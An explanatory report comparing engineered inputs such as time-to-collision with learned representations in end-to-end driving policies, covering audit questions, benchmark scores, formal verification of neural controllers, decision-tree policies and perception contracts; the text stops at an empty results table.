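# Engineered Features and Learned Representations in Auditing Driving Policies

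## How learned driving controllers work and what an audit asks of them

Engineered features and learned representations are two ways of representing a traffic scene in the software that drives a car. An engineered feature is an input quantity that people define by a formula and that has a physical meaning, such as the distance to the car in front or the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A learned representation is the set of internal numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs, usually camera images. Training produces these numbers because they help the network output good driving, and nobody assigns them a meaning. The difference matters to anyone who has to work out why an automated car braked late, or approve such a car for sale, because they can check a distance of 30 m with a tape measure but have no comparable check for one of the many thousands of numbers inside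 a network.

A policy is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into a driving action or a planned path. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) uses a formal definition in which a policy maps each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. A policy can be a page of hand-written rules or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the path the vehicle will follow.

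Early driverless cars relied on many small programs. Stanley, which won the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces learned controllers back to 1988 and ALVINN, a simple neural network that steered using a camera and a laser range finder. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts their commercial turning point in 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Rivian and NVIDIA have since published similar plans.

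### A slower car ahead, in a modular stack

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. Another car is 30 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h).

A modular stack splits driving into stages that pass each other defined quantities. In the usual order, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, sensors deliver camera images, radar returns and laser range readings, and a localisation stage works out where the car is on its map. Perception then reduces the readings to a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. The only entry that matters here is a car in the same lane, 30 m ahead, moving at 14 m/s. Prediction estimates that car's motion over the next few seconds, the planner picks a path and a speed in response, and a control stage converts them into throttle and brake commands.

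PDM-Closed, a simple rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge, assumes that every other road user holds its speed for four seconds. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), it then generates fifteen candidate paths with different target speeds, scores each for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. It generates the candidates with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and a desired gap.

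Suppose one candidate holds a steady 20 m/s. (The formula would normally make the car brake sooner, but steady speeds keep the arithmetic short.) Over four seconds the car covers 80 m and the leader 56 m, so the gap falls from 30 m to 6 m, with no collision inside the four-second window. Whether the planner rejects this candidate depends on the other terms in the score, which an engineer can read in the scoring function.

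An engineer with the log of this drive can read the object list, the predicted motion, all fifteen scores and the brake command. When the car misbehaves, the engineer can follow the outputs back to the earliest wrong one, such as a missed detection. Tampuu and colleagues count this traceability as a major advantage of the design. But perception modules often contain neural networks, so the "30 m" is commonly a learned estimate with a readable label, and it can be wrong. Later modules also cannot recover what perception leaves out, so the planner has no access to brake lights if the object list has no field for them.

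### The same scene in an end-to-end policy

An end-to-end policy is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path, without hand-defined interfaces that the decision must pass through. Chen and colleagues define such systems as "fully differentiable programs". In a differentiable program, the training procedure can calculate how a small change to any adjustable number in the network would change the final plan. It can therefore tune the whole network at once, most often to bring the plans closer to the paths that human drivers took.

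One such policy, from *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), takes in images of 1600 by 900 pixels (1.44 million) from several cameras. The network converts them into an overhead grid of 200 by 200 cells (40,000), each holding learned numbers. A small final component, the planning head, turns the grid into a path. Extracting image features and building the grid take about 118 of the roughly 139 milliseconds in each cycle, and the planning head takes 1.5. Almost all of the computation that determines what matters in the scene happens before the planning head.

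The output is again readable. Most current policies output waypoints, the positions the car should occupy at successive moments, and a separate controller steers the car along them. If the waypoints are half a second apart and the policy is about to slow down behind the leader, the distance between them shrinks, say from 10 m to 7 m, and anyone can see that the car is about to brake. The reason for braking is harder to find. The 30 m gap may be encoded across many numbers in the grid, or the network may rely on something that merely correlates with a short gap, such as the apparent size of the leader's rear window.

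Real designs mix the two. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many systems described that way keep object lists, lane maps or occupancy grids inside the network. UniAD, an influential network from 2023, has recognisable parts for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), learned vectors called "task queries" link these parts. The planner works from the features of the earlier parts, as *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also notes, and a last correction step moves the waypoints away from space that the network predicts will be occupied. Even if an engineer can accurately display the cars UniAD detects, the planner draws on vectors that contain more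 information than the display. Whether the decision has to go through the readable parts therefore matters more to an audit than whether the system has them.

### Time-to-collision

The engineered feature that comes up most often in these debates is time-to-collision, or TTC. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits it to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

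$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

In the running example, TTC is 30 m divided by (20 − 14) m/s, or 5 seconds. With the gap still at 30 m, it rises to 15 seconds if the car slows to 16 m/s, or drops to 2.5 seconds if the leader brakes to 8 m/s instead. The formula applies only while the follower is faster than the leader. *AgentDrive* (2026) includes this condition in its definition and treats 1.0 second as the threshold for a near miss and 0.5 seconds as unsafe. The steady-speed candidate above passed a plain collision check, but it ends its four seconds with a gap of 6 m and a TTC of exactly 1.0 second.

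TTC in this form assumes that both cars keep their current speed. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) judge it well suited to car-following and much weaker at intersections.

### Four places for a readable number

A quantity like time-to-collision (TTC) can appear in four places in a driving system: the inputs, a layer inside the network, a score on the output, or a separate safety monitor. Much of the dispute over whether a system is "interpretable" arises because people have different places in mind.

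When TTC is an input, engineers compute its value beforehand, such as 5 seconds, and give it to the policy. Atakishiyev and colleagues list such "semantic inputs" among the kinds of explanation that a designer can build into a system. An auditor can change the 5 to a 3, hold everything else fixed and record how much harder the car brakes. This experiment is easy to run, and its result is interpretable. But the policy may not use every input it receives, particularly if it also receives camera images.

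A network can also compute the quantity in an inner layer and derive the action from that layer. DeepDriving, an early system, predicted such driving-relevant measurements instead of direct control commands. According to Chen and colleagues, these layers have included the state of a traffic light, the offset from the lane centre and the distance to the leading vehicle. The main question for an audit is whether the action depends only on the named numbers or whether other information can affect it without passing through them.

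As a score, TTC applies to a plan after the policy has produced it. NAVSIM, the benchmark on which researchers now mostly compare end-to-end policies, works this way. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its original score:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

NC stands for the absence of an at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. TTC in this formula is a score for keeping a sufficient time-to-collision, so it isn't measured in seconds. A plan that scores zero for TTC and full marks for everything else gets 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that scores zero for NC gets zero overall, regardless of its other scores. The eight policies that Wang and colleagues compare score between 92.9 and 97.2 out of 100 on the TTC term, but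 these scores don't show whether any of the policies computes a time-to-collision internally.

Some planners also use scores while driving. In trajectory scoring, the planner rates many candidate paths and follows the one with the best rating. PDM-Closed calculates the rating with a formula. In Hydra-MDP, a learned planner, parts of the network produce the ratings after training on human driving and the output of rule-based scorers. An auditor can therefore read the label on each rating but not the calculation behind it.

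The remaining place is a monitor that runs beside the policy and can overrule it. Automatic emergency braking is the familiar case, and Westhofen and colleagues describe how it can use TTC to decide when to warn the driver. Newer systems monitor whole plans. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end stack for core driving next to a "parallel classical safety stack". According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi operator Waymo checks every path that its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, although it describes this checking layer as AI-based too.

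Waymo's case also shows how easily checking a plan gets confused with explaining it. Its stated objection to pure end-to-end designs is that people have trouble understanding how they reach decisions, and Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on them introduces risk. Waymo presents its monitor as the remedy for black boxes. The monitor can stop a bad plan, which may well be worth more than an explanation, but it doesn't show why the plan was chosen. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a partial answer to that problem. It describes a network whose parts communicate through learned vectors and which also outputs objects and road elements, partly so that the checking layer has something definite to check.

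### What an audit asks

An audit examines why a system decided as it did and whether it will decide acceptably in other situations. To do this, auditors need to answer four questions, illustrated here with the car that has just slowed behind the leader.

1. What did the decision depend on? The cause may have been the gap, the leader's brake lights, or simply the fact that the car was already slowing.
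2. What will the system do in a new case? The next leader may be an unlit flatbed trailer at dusk.
3. Can anyone prove a bound on its behaviour, for example that it will never hit a leader that holds its speed?
4. If it does crash, which part failed?

The worry about dependence is practical. Wang and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a small network matched the best published results on a standard driving test using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

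That test was open-loop, and its weakness is typical. In open-loop testing, researchers feed a policy recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with what the human driver did next. The policy never controls the car. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and must handle the results of its own errors. Across seven policies, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. NAVSIM's richer score matched closed-loop results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight policies.

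A benchmark can rank policies in nearly the right order and still overstate how well all of them drive. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested policies on ordinary right-angle turns. On NAVSIM, the plans of four leading policies succeeded on 86–95% of turn samples. When the same four policies drove turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. NAVSIM only tests positions that a human driver reached, so a policy's own small errors never build up there, as they do in the simulators. For three policies, rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry caused them to fail between a fifth and a third of the turns that each otherwise passed. For readable and opaque policies alike, open-loop results such as NAVSIM's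 are weak evidence on their own of how a policy will handle new cases.

A formula has a clearer advantage in proof than in testing. For example, a rule might brake at 6 m/s² from the moment the time to collision falls to 2 seconds until the gap stops closing. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, it starts braking with 12 m left and uses 3 m of that gap. Algebra shows that the rule prevents contact at any closing speed below 24 m/s, provided that the leader holds its speed, the brakes deliver the full 6 m/s² and the measured gap is correct. A proof of the same claim for a policy that works from pixels would have to cover every image a camera could take of a car 12 m ahead.

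After a crash, a modular system's log often shows which stage went wrong. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained network can be harder to debug, and that even when it performs well, it may be unclear which component is responsible.

Certification, unlike an audit, is a decision by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The requirements may cover the development process as well as the finished car. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, sorts hazards into four levels from A to D and prescribes how engineers should specify and test software. The manufacturer may also have to supply a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe. None of this strictly requires that anyone can explain an individual decision, so an opaque policy might qualify on the strength of its test record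 and a good monitor. A planner that engineers can easily understand might still fail because it drives badly. NVIDIA calls the perception and planning stack that accompanies its end-to-end network "safety-certified", and describes the network itself as the part designed for complex real-world scenarios.

People disagree about how to build a driving policy that can satisfy both auditors and certifiers. Supporters of engineered inputs want the policy to act on a small set of quantities that people have defined and can measure. Supporters of end-to-end learning want the network to form its own description of the scene from sensor data, and want people to judge it by how it drives. Others would train a network on sensor data but make it base its decisions on concepts that people have named, such as "slower car ahead", so that a person can read and, if necessary, correct them.

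## The case for engineered inputs

The best-known argument for this position comes from outside driving. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to a practice spreading through medicine and criminal justice, where developers trained a model that nobody could follow and then trained a second model to explain it. She argued that if the second model matched the first on every case, nobody would need the first, so the second must differ somewhere. Even if the second model is right 90% of the time, a person looking at a single explanation can't tell whether it is among the 10% that are wrong.

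Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. But COMPAS may well rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. An auditor could make the same mistake by fitting a simple rule about gaps to a driving policy that actually responds to brake lights.

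Rudin wants developers to use models that people can understand without a separate explanation, such as a short list of if-then rules. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%, and the real gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and a co-author say that high-stakes decisions shouldn't use black boxes "unless absolutely necessary", and they doubt that black boxes ever are.

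Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data "with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features". The object list that reaches a planner fits that description, unlike a camera image. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her argument is therefore much stronger for the planner than for perception, but it doesn't settle whether a planner restricted to a few numbers drives as well as one that isn't.

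### Proving something about a controller

The other argument comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a proof needs, among other things, a mathematical model of the system and a mathematical statement of the property. Engineered features make both easy to write down. Take a toy controller that sets the braking, in m/s², from the time-to-collision in seconds and the car's own speed in m/s:

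$$\text{braking} = \max(0,\ 8 - 3\cdot\text{TTC} + 0.1\cdot\text{speed})$$

The claim to prove is that the controller brakes at 3 m/s² or more whenever TTC is between 0 and 2 seconds and speed is between 10 and 20 m/s. A longer TTC lowers the sum inside the brackets and a higher speed raises it, so the sum is smallest at the longest TTC and the lowest speed, where it is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. The maximum of 0 and 3 is 3, so the claim holds. This short calculation covers infinitely many situations, which test drives can't do.

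If the engineer stretches the range to a TTC of 4 seconds, the claim fails. At 4 seconds and 10 m/s the sum is −3, so the controller doesn't brake at all. Verification software returns such a point as a counterexample, and the engineer can then decide whether the controller is wrong or the claim was too ambitious. (Here it was the claim. Four seconds is a long time.)

Deriving a claim about crashes from a bound on braking requires a model of how the cars move. Suppose the car ahead holds a steady speed of at least 10 m/s. The follower travels at no more than 20 m/s, so it closes at no more than 10 m/s. When TTC falls to 2 seconds at that closing speed, the gap is 20 m, and braking at 3 m/s² uses 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m of it before the cars' speeds match. At lower closing speeds, braking uses a smaller share of the gap. The brakes may ease off if TTC climbs back above 2 seconds, but the next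 time it falls to 2, the same calculation applies at a closing speed no higher than before. The cars therefore never touch, provided that the two inputs are correct and the brakes respond as commanded.

The max(0, …) in the toy example is also a standard building block of neural networks, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic like the sum above. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

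### Why the proof doesn't carry over to images

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The size of this input is one problem, and defining the region a proof must cover is another. The toy proof began with a region defined by four numbers (0 and 2 seconds, 10 and 20 m/s). To prove that a policy brakes for a pedestrian 20 m ahead, someone would first have to define the region of images that show a pedestrian 20 m ahead.

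An engineer might start from one photograph and let every pixel value vary by up to 5 in either direction. The resulting box contains versions of that photograph with faint noise. It excludes a photograph of the same pedestrian half a step to the left, because many pixels have changed from coat to wall.

The engineer widens the box to include two photographs, one of a pedestrian in a white coat against a dark wall and one of a pedestrian in a dark coat against a white wall. The coat pixels are 230 in the first and 25 in the second, and the wall pixels are the reverse. Each pixel in the box can now take any value from 25 to 230, so the box also contains a plain grey image with 128 everywhere and a low-contrast picture of an empty road. A policy proven to brake for every image in the box would therefore brake even when the road is empty.

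*CAMUS* (2019) describes a difficulty with using a more sophisticated shape than a box. Most arrays of pixel values are meaningless, and nobody can describe which ones aren't. Anyone who could state exactly which images contain a pedestrian, and where, would have "already solved the initial problem" of safe self-driving. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the ISO 26262 standard, attributes the difficulty to vocabulary, because a formal specification needs terms for the things it constrains and a pixel array doesn't supply any.

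### Aircraft that avoid each other

The first serious demonstration of proofs about a neural controller came from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, and they explored replacing the table with neural networks that take up less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that the prototype networks gave sound advice. Until then, dedicated verification tools had handled networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units.

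The system uses seven quantities defined by engineers: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading angle, the two aircraft's speeds, the previous advice, and the time until loss of vertical separation. The last is similar to time-to-collision, since it counts the seconds until the aircraft are no longer safely apart in height. The developers chose nine fixed values for this time, combined each with the five possible pieces of previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. The vertical time and the previous advice therefore select the network, and the other five quantities are its inputs. Each network has 300 ReLU units and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

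Reluplex, the verifier, looks for an input that breaks the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search it lets some units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time, and it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs keep failing. If the search ends without finding a violating input, the property holds everywhere in the stated region. Some of the results:

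| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
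| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulation, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The requirement itself was wrong, and engineered inputs at least let people discover this by reading it.

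These properties all concern the advice, not whether two aircraft that follow it will avoid colliding. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### What verifiers can handle now

Those solving times are out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in the field's annual competition settled all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu set, each within a limit of 116 seconds, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, Vibecheck, was developed in two months with an AI coding assistant. The competition has also grown, from 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. The set closest to this report's subject concerns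 an adaptive cruise controller, and the winning tool settled all 50 of its questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16. But each property is only that limited changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, won't change the network's answer. Even properties this narrow are often false. On 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs, the best tool found 36 counterexamples and no tool found a proof.

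Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, though the winner gave only one such answer in more than three thousand. Anyone who uses such a proof in a safety case also has to justify trusting the verifier.

Researchers have tried to extend these proofs to controllers that work from a camera. This is difficult because no formula turns the state of a complex scene into an image, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes. Researchers usually replace the camera with a small neural network that generates an image for a given state, then verify the generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion together. Early work did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with images of 8 by 16 pixels. Instead of using a learned generator, *Verification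 of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how the objects in an image shift as the state changes, for textbook tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) is the most advanced attempt on a car. A simulated car with a front camera must stop short of a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another turns that distance and the car's speed into a braking command. The team divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine for each cell whether the car always stops in time. For greyscale images, the best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in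 each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For colour images, they have decided over 80% of the cells so far.

This progress narrows the gap that defenders of engineered inputs point to, but a 512 by 512 colour image still has 256 times as many numbers as the colour images in this test. The guarantee also covers only the generator's pictures, which have no formal connection to a real camera's. The more accurate of two distance-estimating networks was harder to verify. In ten processor-hours the team could prove 120 cells safe with a small network, but only 10 with a larger one of a different design that was more than twice as accurate.

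The theorem is about starting distance and speed. Even when the controller takes pixels as input, its verifiers state what they have proved in engineered quantities, because they have no other way to specify which situations the proof covers.

### Controllers written as decision trees

ACAS Xu satisfies the formal-methods argument but not Rudin's. Its inputs are meaningful and its behaviour is provable, but nobody can follow the computation through its 300 units. A decision tree over engineered features could satisfy both arguments. It applies a series of threshold tests, such as "is TTC below 2 seconds?", that ends in an action.

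Good decision trees are hard to train directly, so VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), trains them to copy a neural network that already performs well. The tree plays, the network labels each situation that comes up with the action it would have taken, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the labels collected so far. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be more harmful, so the tree doesn't use branches on moments when any action would work. To get a perfect score at the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and end points together), while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. Even so, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't offer the best available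 trade-off between size and performance.

A decision tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a simplified Pong took 31. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the Pong tree never loses, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. They read the tree, found the bad decision and added one test at the top. The proof then succeeded, and each run took less than five seconds. Being able to understand a fault, repair it and prove the repair is about the strongest argument for engineered inputs.

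The trees that play Pong receive positions and velocities, although the network used to train the tree for the full-size game works from images. Bastani and colleagues consider this restriction on inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems.

There is less evidence from driving. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja and colleagues skip the copying step and train trees with the gradient methods used for neural networks. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) takes the same approach. In *ADRD* (2025), a language model writes the driving tree. The trees grew as traffic became more difficult, and at one of the higher traffic densities the depth jumped to 34, so a single decision could involve 34 tests in a row. Asking for an aggressive driving style instead of a cautious one also made the tree deeper.

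A tree can be too large for a person to trace a single decision, or too large for them to predict its behavior as a whole. *SPOT* (2025) says that a person can follow a tree of limited size by hand, from the first test to the action. A balanced tree with 31 nodes has 16 end points and reaches any of them in four tests. The 769-node tree has 385 end points, some of which must lie at least nine tests down. Nine is the top of the range that Rudin gives for how many items people can keep in mind at once, seven plus or minus two. An investigator could still work through nine tests to find out why the car braked once, but nobody can hold 385 rules in mind and foresee what the tree will do on another road. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly says that VIPER's deep trees always yield the rule behind an action, but that people can't carry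 out the computation themselves.

There is no fixed number of nodes beyond which a tree becomes unreadable. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) notes that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests use clearer attributes. Splitting an explanation into levels can also help. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses trees to explain a safety monitor that keeps a simulated highway car 20 m from other cars, and the split mostly made the explanation more compact than a single tree.

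How much performance a tree loses when its size is capped depends on the task. In the pruning study, trees limited to a size of 1,024 matched their neural teachers on simple control problems but earned only 56% of the teacher's reward on a simulated running robot. VIPER kept 96% on a similar task, but its teacher was weaker and its tree had 9,757 nodes, too many to be readable in any ordinary sense.

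Machines can check decision trees that are too large for people to read. For the 769-node tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated in under three seconds how far the inputs could shift from a given situation before the action changed. For a neural network on the same inputs, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five test points and hadn't finished the other after an hour. Today's verifiers have made that advantage much smaller. Having few, describable inputs therefore matters most for proof, and a small neural network may do as well as a tree. The model also has to be small if a person is to anticipate the car's behaviour, and it isn't clear that a tree small enough for that can drive in dense traffic.

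### A proof that rests on perception

The obvious objection is that all these proofs begin with "provided that the inputs are correct". The distance is usually a learned estimate, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) says flatly that such estimates "cannot be trusted to make safety-critical decisions". If perception places a stationary truck 60 m away when it is 20 m away, the controller will do exactly what the engineers proved it would do, and hit the truck. (Time-to-collision can also mislead when it is measured perfectly, which is a separate problem.)

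Perception contracts are the most developed answer. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract as a mapping from each true state to a set of values that perception might report. The set must contain every value the real perception module outputs for that state within a stated range of environments. Engineers then prove that the vehicle stays safe whichever value in the set the controller receives, so they need to bound perception's errors rather than show that perception is correct.

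Suppose the toy controller's perception system can overestimate TTC by half a second. At a true TTC of 2 seconds, the controller may receive 2.5, and the guaranteed braking falls from 3 to 8 − 7.5 + 1 = 1.5 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, matching speeds with that braking takes 33 m, but only 20 m are available, so the earlier proof of no contact no longer holds. The engineer can also work backwards from the available distance. Matching speeds within 20 m takes braking of 2.5 m/s², which the controller guarantees only if the overestimate stays below a sixth of a second. At that gap and closing speed, this corresponds to an error of about 1.7 m in the measured distance, which gives the perception team a target to test against.

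Researchers have built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and used them to prove that the car stays in its lane. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) did the same for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Their method finds the conditions under which the proof holds, and can also find conditions that may break it, such as a low sun. These contracts give the values that may be reported for each true state, but a moving car has only the reported value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore shows how to learn a bound on the error for each reported value. The controller can use this bound to compensate, for example by braking earlier when the bound is wide.

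These contracts answer part of the objection. Safety can be proved from the contract, but whether perception meets the contract has to be inferred from samples, and that inference is only as good as the range of weather, light and objects in them. An error bound also helps little when perception misses an object altogether. If an unlit trailer never enters the object list, there is no time-to-collision estimate for the bound to apply to, and a monitor that relies on the same list won't catch the omission. An investigator would still find an empty list in the log and a trailer in the recording, and would know which part of the system to examine first.

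## The case for end-to-end learning

Supporters of end-to-end learning would blame the object list itself for the missing trailer, since the camera may have recorded a faint outline that never reached the planner. They would instead train the whole system together to drive well.

Chen and colleagues point out that engineers train the modules of a conventional stack for different goals. They train a detector for average precision, which rewards finding many objects with few false alarms, while the planner is meant to drive safely and comfortably. Missing a car parked behind a fence can lower average precision as much as missing a car braking in the lane ahead, and errors in each module carry over to the next. In joint training, the error in the final plan is also used to adjust the vision layers, so the network gets better at detecting whatever affects the plan.

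Rare situations supply another reason. Nobody can write a rule for each of them, though Nebot and Berrio Perez note that engineers may spend years trying. In the usual recipe they describe, a network first copies good human drivers from a large fleet. Reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a formula rewards the outcomes, then improves it on cases it handles badly. They take early results, including Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, as a sign that such systems cope with unusual traffic. (The pilot began with a safety driver in the passenger seat.)

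End-to-end learning also has commercial appeal. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that companies no longer need staff to label objects and need fewer programmers to connect the modules. Koopman considers the approach "seductive" for carmakers but dangerous.

If nobody can interpret the parts of a driving policy, the safety case has to rest mostly on results, which takes a lot of driving. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses US crash statistics to put the rate at about one collision per 16,000 hours. To be 95% confident that a policy does no worse, a company would need about 48,000 hours without a collision. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day could do that in seven weeks. Testing for fatal crashes would take far longer because they are far rarer. Koopman adds that a robotaxi rebuilt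 around an end-to-end network is "a completely different vehicle", so its maker can't count the old system's miles. It is less clear how much of the record still counts after a minor retraining.

### What the object list leaves out

The argument from lost information has a simple mathematical core. Call the sensor data *x* and the object list that perception derives from it *g(x)*. Any planner that works from the list can also be described as a planner that works from the sensor data, since it could compute the list first. So if *L* is the average cost of bad driving, the best planner on the full data can't be worse than the best planner on the list:

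$$\min_{\pi} L\big(\pi(x)\big) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'} L\big(\pi'(g(x))\big)$$

The full data helps when two scenes produce the same list but call for different actions. For example, a lead vehicle 30 m ahead at 14 m/s may have its brake lights on or off. If the list holds only positions and speeds, the time-to-collision is 5 seconds in both cases, and the planner must respond the same way. Xiong and colleagues name brake lights and hand signals as cues that such lists omit.

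But the inequality compares the best possible planners, and training on finite data may find neither of them. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that end-to-end systems are more prone to malfunction because high-dimensional inputs offer more "shortcuts" to learn. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the extra information helps in practice.

Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company Applied Intuition, ran one of the more direct tests of end-to-end learning. They first trained a policy through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulated scene. Its inputs were the true positions, speeds and sizes of other road users, along with lane data. They then tried to reproduce its driving from camera images. In the modular version, a perception network estimated the objects and lanes and passed them to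 the trained policy. In the end-to-end version, a vision network learned to reproduce the policy's internal features and choice of action directly from images. A third network copied human drivers' actions. All three used the same 1.83 million frames and the same amount of computation.

The team tested them in HUGSim, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds photorealistic scenes from recorded drives. On scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the results were as follows (higher is better):

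| What the policy worked from | Driving score |
|---|---|
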